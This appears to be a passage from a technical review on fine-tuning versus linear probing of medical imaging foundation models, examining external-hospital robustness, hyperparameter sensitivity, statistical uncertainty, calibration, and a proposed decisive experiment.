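Engelmann and Bernabeu (2025), in *Training a high-performance retinal foundation model with half-the-data*, found that a linear head on their own encoder, RETFound-Green, performed about as well as a fully fine-tuned version of the original RETFound. The two pretrained models differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the adaptation method. The researchers also ran it separately from their external test.

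The original encoder learned from about 904,000 images by reconstructing hidden parts pixel by pixel. RETFound-Green learned from 75,000 images with a training objective that targets more abstract features, and it takes larger input images. Larger images may matter a good deal for retinopathy, whose early signs can be tiny. The comparison shows that a hospital can sometimes choose a better encoder instead of fine-tuning a worse one, but not how fine-tuning affects either encoder.

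One external test trained diabetic retinopathy classifiers on one dataset and tested them on another with very different patients. RETFound-Green had 41 statistically significant wins, against 17 for DERETFound, another retinal encoder, and 6 for the original RETFound. These counts make the results look more certain than they are, because each significance test compared scores over 100 random resamples of the same test images, and with that many resamples even a trivial difference becomes significant. The test also compared encoders, so it doesn't show the effect of fine-tuning.

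Engelmann and Bernabeu also found signs of something like a site signature. In two-dimensional maps of the original RETFound's features, the IDRiD photographs formed two clusters that did not correspond to disease, although they were all taken in one place with one type of camera. The researchers suggest that conditions may have changed over the eight years of collection. Another dataset, of premature infants, formed three clusters and came from three camera systems, but they didn't check whether the clusters matched the cameras.

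### The tests still missing

None of these studies used both methods to adapt a large encoder pretrained on chest radiographs, such as Ark+, to one hospital's labels and then tested both versions at another hospital. *BenchMD* has the right design but a small, weak encoder. The Italian experiment has stronger encoders, but it pools five training hospitals and uses one learning rate for everything. Lian and colleagues' encoders would be a good starting point, since models tuned on CheXpert could be tested on the NIH images for the findings that both collections label. The RSNA collection would not be an external cohort for a model tuned on NIH images, because it consists of NIH radiographs with new expert labels.

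Nouyed and colleagues' test on retinal photographs is matched, but it is small and updates only two blocks. Zoellin and colleagues' benchmark includes code for both methods and the Messidor, APTOS and IDRiD datasets, which are all graded on the same retinopathy scale. Training on each dataset and testing on the other two would require no new labels. The benchmark also includes glaucoma tasks, but only with internal tests, so these studies don't measure how fine-tuning affects glaucoma detection at a new hospital.

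## Experimental choices that change which method wins

Changing a single setting can reverse a comparison between two ways of fine-tuning. The clearest example is *Medical Image Segmentation* (November 2026), which compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at several ranks. Both methods were used to adapt DINOv2-Small, a transformer with 22.1 million weights pretrained on everyday photographs, to outline polyps, breast tumours and skin lesions.

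The table shows LoRA's Dice score minus full fine-tuning's after 20 epochs, so positive numbers mean LoRA scored higher. A seed is the number that fixes a training run's random choices.

| Test set | LoRA at low rank | LoRA at rank 32 | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, ISIC 2016 | −0.004 (rank 8) | +0.003 | three |
| Skin, ISIC 2017 | −0.017 (rank 8) | −0.002 | three |
| Skin, PH2 | +0.001 (rank 8) | +0.003 | three |
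| Polyps, CVC-ColonDB | −0.024 (rank 4) | +0.022 | one |

On ISIC 2016, full fine-tuning beat LoRA at rank 8 (p = 0.001), but LoRA beat full fine-tuning at rank 32 (p = 0.002). Researchers who tried only rank 8, a common default, would have had three runs and a significance test to support the claim that full fine-tuning is better.

Both differences are tiny, and the p-values make them look more reliable than they are. The test checks whether the differences on individual images consistently favor one method. It doesn't account for variation between training runs, so it can't show whether three new runs would give the same winner. Repeating one polyp run with identical settings changed its external Dice by up to 0.013. The ISIC 2016 and 2017 images come from the same archive as the training images, so PH2 is the only independent skin collection. LoRA led there at both ranks.

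The polyp reversal is larger but comes from one seed. LoRA's lead at rank 32 was 0.022 with that seed but 0.002 averaged over three seeds, which is close to a tie. The published averages imply that full fine-tuning led by about 0.008 across the other two seeds. The researchers did not repeat the rank 4 comparison with other seeds. The learning-rate, training-length and frozen-baseline results below, from the same study, also come from single runs.

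### Learning rate and training length

Full fine-tuning looked clearly worse in an early version of the study, which used one learning rate for the whole encoder and stopped after 15 epochs. It came close to LoRA after the researchers gave the lower layers smaller learning rates, raised the rate gradually at the start and trained for longer.

The learning rate mattered even for BitFit, which trains only the bias terms. These are its Dice scores on polyps at four rates.

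| Learning rate | Internal validation | CVC-ColonDB (external) | ETIS (external) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.887 | 0.726 | 0.651 |
| 0.003 | 0.871 | 0.729 | 0.569 |
| 0.001 | 0.896 | 0.720 | 0.687 |
| 0.0003 | 0.883 | 0.689 | 0.660 |

On ETIS, scores at the best and worst learning rates differ by 0.118, about seven times the largest gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning in any of the three-seed comparisons. Tuning one method's learning rate carefully and guessing the other's can therefore change which method wins. This study has a mild form of the problem because the researchers searched for BitFit's rate separately for each kind of image but kept LoRA and full fine-tuning at rates from earlier experiments. BitFit beat rank-32 LoRA on both external breast collections, by 0.020 and 0.040, and some of that lead may come from the extra search.

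Too little training can make a lower rank appear to lack capacity. On BrEaST, an external breast collection, rank 16 beat rank 4 by 0.030 after 20 epochs but by only 0.001 after 40, so rank 4 had needed longer training rather than more weights. On the internal breast images, the gap barely changed, from 0.040 to 0.038, so a researcher looking only at those would have concluded that the task needs the higher rank.

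Experimental settings can reverse an explanation as well as a ranking. The researchers first found that LoRA kept the encoder's early features closer to their pretrained values than full fine-tuning did, but that analysis used different ranks and sample sizes for polyps and skin. When these were matched, LoRA moved the features further for both, at every layer. The researchers attribute this to the small learning rates that full fine-tuning used in the lower layers. Haralovic and colleagues found the same with MedSAM, where LoRA also had the higher learning rate.

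### Stopping on internal validation data

Most studies use performance on held-out images from the training hospital to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Those images may not identify the best model for another hospital, as the optimiser results on the lymph-node patches showed. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), networks with 95% internal accuracy on the Camelyon17 lymph-node patches had between about 50% and 95% accuracy at the unseen hospital. The spread remained after averaging each network's results over ten training runs.

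Changing the number of epochs can move internal and external accuracy in opposite directions. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) took ten networks that the developers of the Camelyon17 benchmark had trained with different seeds. They froze each encoder and retrained only the last layer of the network, for one to ten epochs and with ten seeds. For nearly every network, the retrained versions with slightly higher internal accuracy had lower external accuracy. The seed used for retraining made little difference.

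Linear probing therefore has this problem too. The trade-off is also easy to miss, since it disappeared when Teney and colleagues plotted only the classifiers trained for ten epochs and pooled all ten networks. If a study trained every model for the same number of epochs, its results would show only that models with equal internal scores have different external scores.

Choosing settings on internal data does not always lower external scores by much. In five of six searches in *Medical Image Segmentation*, the setting with the best internal score was not the best on at least one external collection. But in the BitFit search above, the setting chosen on internal data still had the highest average over the three external polyp collections (0.757, against 0.744 for the next best). Internal validation seems to work well for rejecting poor settings but poorly for choosing between good ones.

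### Labels, training sites and the frozen baseline

Having more labels does not consistently favour full fine-tuning, although reviews often explain disagreements by the number of labels. Phuntsho and colleagues describe two CT examples. Pai and colleagues found that full fine-tuning beat a frozen encoder with all the labels (balanced accuracy 0.804 against 0.779), but its performance fell faster as they removed labels. Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues found that LoRA was slightly worse than full fine-tuning with one labelled scan and slightly better with ten or thirty.

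Comparing results by label count is more useful within a task than between tasks. In the November study, rank-32 LoRA led a network trained from scratch by 0.191 with 130 polyp images and by 0.066 with 1,305, but by only 0.013 with 518 skin images. A difference between a polyp study and a skin study is therefore weak evidence about the effect of dataset size.

The effect of the number of training hospitals is also hard to isolate. Full fine-tuning hurt UNI when the training slides came from one Japanese department and helped KimiaNet when the training patches came from four Dutch hospitals, but the encoders, tasks and recipes also differed. Adding hospitals usually adds patients too. A fair test would compare training on 1,000 cases from one hospital with training on 250 cases from each of four, using the same encoder and the same external cohorts.

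The choice of frozen baseline affects whether fine-tuning seems to erode robustness, because erosion is measured against that baseline. In the November study, the frozen model's average Dice on the external polyp collections was 0.614. BitFit reached 0.757, full fine-tuning 0.773 and rank-32 LoRA 0.778, so every method that changed the encoder seemed to improve robustness greatly. But a network trained from scratch reached 0.737, which suggests that the frozen model was badly handicapped. Its head had only 385 weights and turned a 16-by-16 grid of features into an outline in a single linear step.

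The researchers chose this head to measure how much the encoder had to change, and they call the frozen version a minimal baseline. A larger head on the same frozen features might close part of the gap, as it did for H-optimus-0 on dividing cells. Fine-tuning can damage useful features and still appear harmless if it is compared with a weak baseline.

### How much one external cohort can show

Even with ideal settings, a difference between two methods may be due to chance. In Enda and colleagues' study, linearly probed UNI correctly diagnosed 479 of the 698 Vienna cases (68.6%). The standard error of a proportion p measured on n cases is √(p(1 − p)/n), here √(0.686 × 0.314 / 698) = 0.0176. The 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors (3.4 points) either side of 68.6%, or 65.2% to 72.1%. The fine-tuned model correctly diagnosed 470 cases (67.3%), well inside that interval.

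Treating the two scores as independent overstates the error in their difference, because both models diagnosed the same patients. A case that both get right, or both get wrong, doesn't help decide which model is better. Let n be the total number of cases, b the number that only the probed model got right, and c the number that only the fine-tuned model got right. The probed model's lead is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n. For a given lead and number of cases, the standard error is smaller when the models disagree on fewer cases.

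Here b − c is 9. Enda and colleagues don't report b or c, but of the 70 diffuse IDH-mutant astrocytomas, the probed model got 58 right and the fine-tuned one 34, so b is at least 24 and c is at least 15. At those minimums, the lead is 1.3 ± 1.8 points. Testing the two models on separate groups of 698 patients would have given a margin of ±4.9 points. Pairing makes the interval much narrower, but it still includes zero.

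The evidence that fine-tuning reduced accuracy on diffuse astrocytomas is stronger. In the least favourable case the counts allow, only the probed model was right on 36 of them and only the fine-tuned model on 12. Two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven less than once in a thousand times. But this subtype stood out only after the results were known, which weakens the evidence somewhat.

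The margins that Enda and colleagues give for macro recall in Vienna, 0.01 for the probed UNI and 0.02 for the fine-tuned one, are the spread across five training runs. Any two of those runs shared three quarters of their training cases, and all five models were tested on the same Vienna patients. The spread therefore shows how much the score depends on small changes in the training set, but not how it would change with other patients or at another hospital.

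Adding patients to a single external cohort, such as the one from Vienna, reduces uncertainty only about that site. A department's model might be used at other hospitals, where the results could be very different. In the KimiaNet experiment of Sikaroudi and colleagues, the gain from full fine-tuning over linear probing ranged from 1.2 points at one held-out hospital to 14.9 at another, so a study that tested at only one of them could have shown almost no benefit or a large one.

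Studies may also have fewer independent external test sets than they seem to. The November study found that all 60 images in CVC-T, a standard external test set for polyp models, also appear in CVC-ColonDB, another standard test set. Checking for identical files would have missed the overlap because the files differ, even though the pixels match.

Small leads on small test sets are normal in this field. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) analysed 347 papers from MICCAI 2023, a leading conference on medical image computing. Among the classification papers, the median lead of the best method over the second was 0.01 in accuracy, and the median test set had 500 images. A study would need at least eight times as many images to support a lead that small.

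For each paper, Christodoulou and colleagues estimated the probability that the winning method was not really better. This probability was above 5% for 86% of the classification papers and 53% of the segmentation papers. Few papers report how often two models are right on the same cases, so the team estimated that overlap from other data. High and low estimates led to the same conclusion. *Confidence intervals uncovered* (2024) found that only one of the 221 segmentation papers at the same conference reported confidence intervals.

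### Calibration and decision thresholds

Two studies can also disagree because one measures how well a model ranks patients and the other measures how good its decisions are. AUROC measures only the ranking, so a model can have a high AUROC despite poor calibration or a cut-off that no longer suits the patients.

Suppose a model gives two patients with a disease scores of 0.80 and 0.70, and two healthy patients scores of 0.30 and 0.20. With a cut-off of 0.5, it classifies all four correctly. At another hospital, a paler stain lowers every score, and four similar patients get 0.40, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.10. AUROC is 1 at both hospitals, but at the second the model misses both patients with the disease. A cut-off of 0.25 would classify all four correctly there without any change to the encoder.

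*High AUROC can mask decision failure in sepsis transcriptomic classifiers* describes a model that detects sepsis from gene activity rather than images. In three external cohorts its AUROC was at least 0.999, but at the original cut-off of 0.5 it classified every patient as negative, so its balanced accuracy was 0.50, the same as random guessing.

Prevalence alone can cause a similar failure. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of chest radiographs showed pneumonia, so the odds of pneumonia before considering the image are 0.342/0.658, or 0.52. If a model calibrated there gives a patient a 50% probability, or odds of 1, the image has raised the odds by a factor of 1.92. At the NIH, where prevalence was 1.2%, the same image would raise the odds from 0.012 to 0.023, a probability of 2.3%. If prevalence were the only difference between the hospitals, AUROC would stay the same, but nearly all the model's probabilities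 would be far too high at the NIH.

Two external tests can distinguish a shifted cut-off, which is easy to correct, from damaged features. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* recommends choosing cut-offs on the development data and testing them unchanged on external cohorts. This measures how the model would perform if a hospital installed it without adjustment. Repeating the test with a cut-off fitted to some of the new hospital's labelled cases would show how much of the performance drop remains. If fine-tuning does worse than linear probing in the first test but not in the second, it probably hasn't damaged the pretrained features.

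### What the published studies report

Phuntsho and colleagues reviewed 705 studies and found no consistent ranking of frozen, parameter-efficient and full updating. They confirmed that 173 of the studies (24.5%) tested their models on an independent external cohort. Only 10 (1.4%) reported calibration or uncertainty. They rated the strength of evidence as moderate in 655 studies, low in 50 and high in none.

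Of the 705 studies, 473 compared versions of the same pretrained model closely enough for the reviewers to attribute a difference to the adaptation. In 138 of those, at least one version was tested externally. Only 68 of the 705 reported how many weights they trained, so readers usually can't tell how large the update was. Because there are so few matched external tests and so many settings that can change the result, the lack of a consistent winner doesn't show that the methods perform equally well.

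### An experiment that would isolate erosion

A decisive experiment would start every method from the same pretrained weights and train on cases from one hospital. It would compare linear probing, a larger head on the frozen encoder, LP-FT, LoRA and full fine-tuning, then apply weight interpolation to the fine-tuned models. Running it with two encoders, one with strong frozen features and one with weaker ones, would test whether feature quality determines which method wins.

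The researchers would try the same number of settings for each method, for example twelve combinations of learning rate, training length and, for LoRA, rank. The frozen models would get the same random image augmentation as the others, since several of the studies above gave it only to the fine-tuned models. The researchers would choose settings using only the training hospital's validation cases, then repeat the chosen setting with five seeds. For the five trained methods, that makes 60 search runs and 25 final runs for each training hospital and encoder. Scoring the rejected settings on the external cohorts would show whether a method lost because it was worse or because the internal validation cases led to a poor choice of settings.

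The test would need many external hospitals that supplied no training or validation images. The KimiaNet gains, which had a standard deviation of 5.7 points across the five hospitals, give a rough idea of how many. With that much variation, the 95% margin of error on an average difference is about 7 points with five hospitals, 4 with ten and 3 with twenty. Detecting a four-point loss, the size of UNI's fall in macro recall in Vienna, would therefore take more than ten hospitals, however many patients each contributed.

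For each external hospital, the researchers would compare each adapted model with the best frozen model on the same patients. They would report AUROC, calibration, and accuracy at both the original cut-off and a refitted one. They would calculate the final average and its uncertainty interval across hospitals rather than across patients or training runs. Repeating the study with a different training hospital would show whether the first one was unusual.
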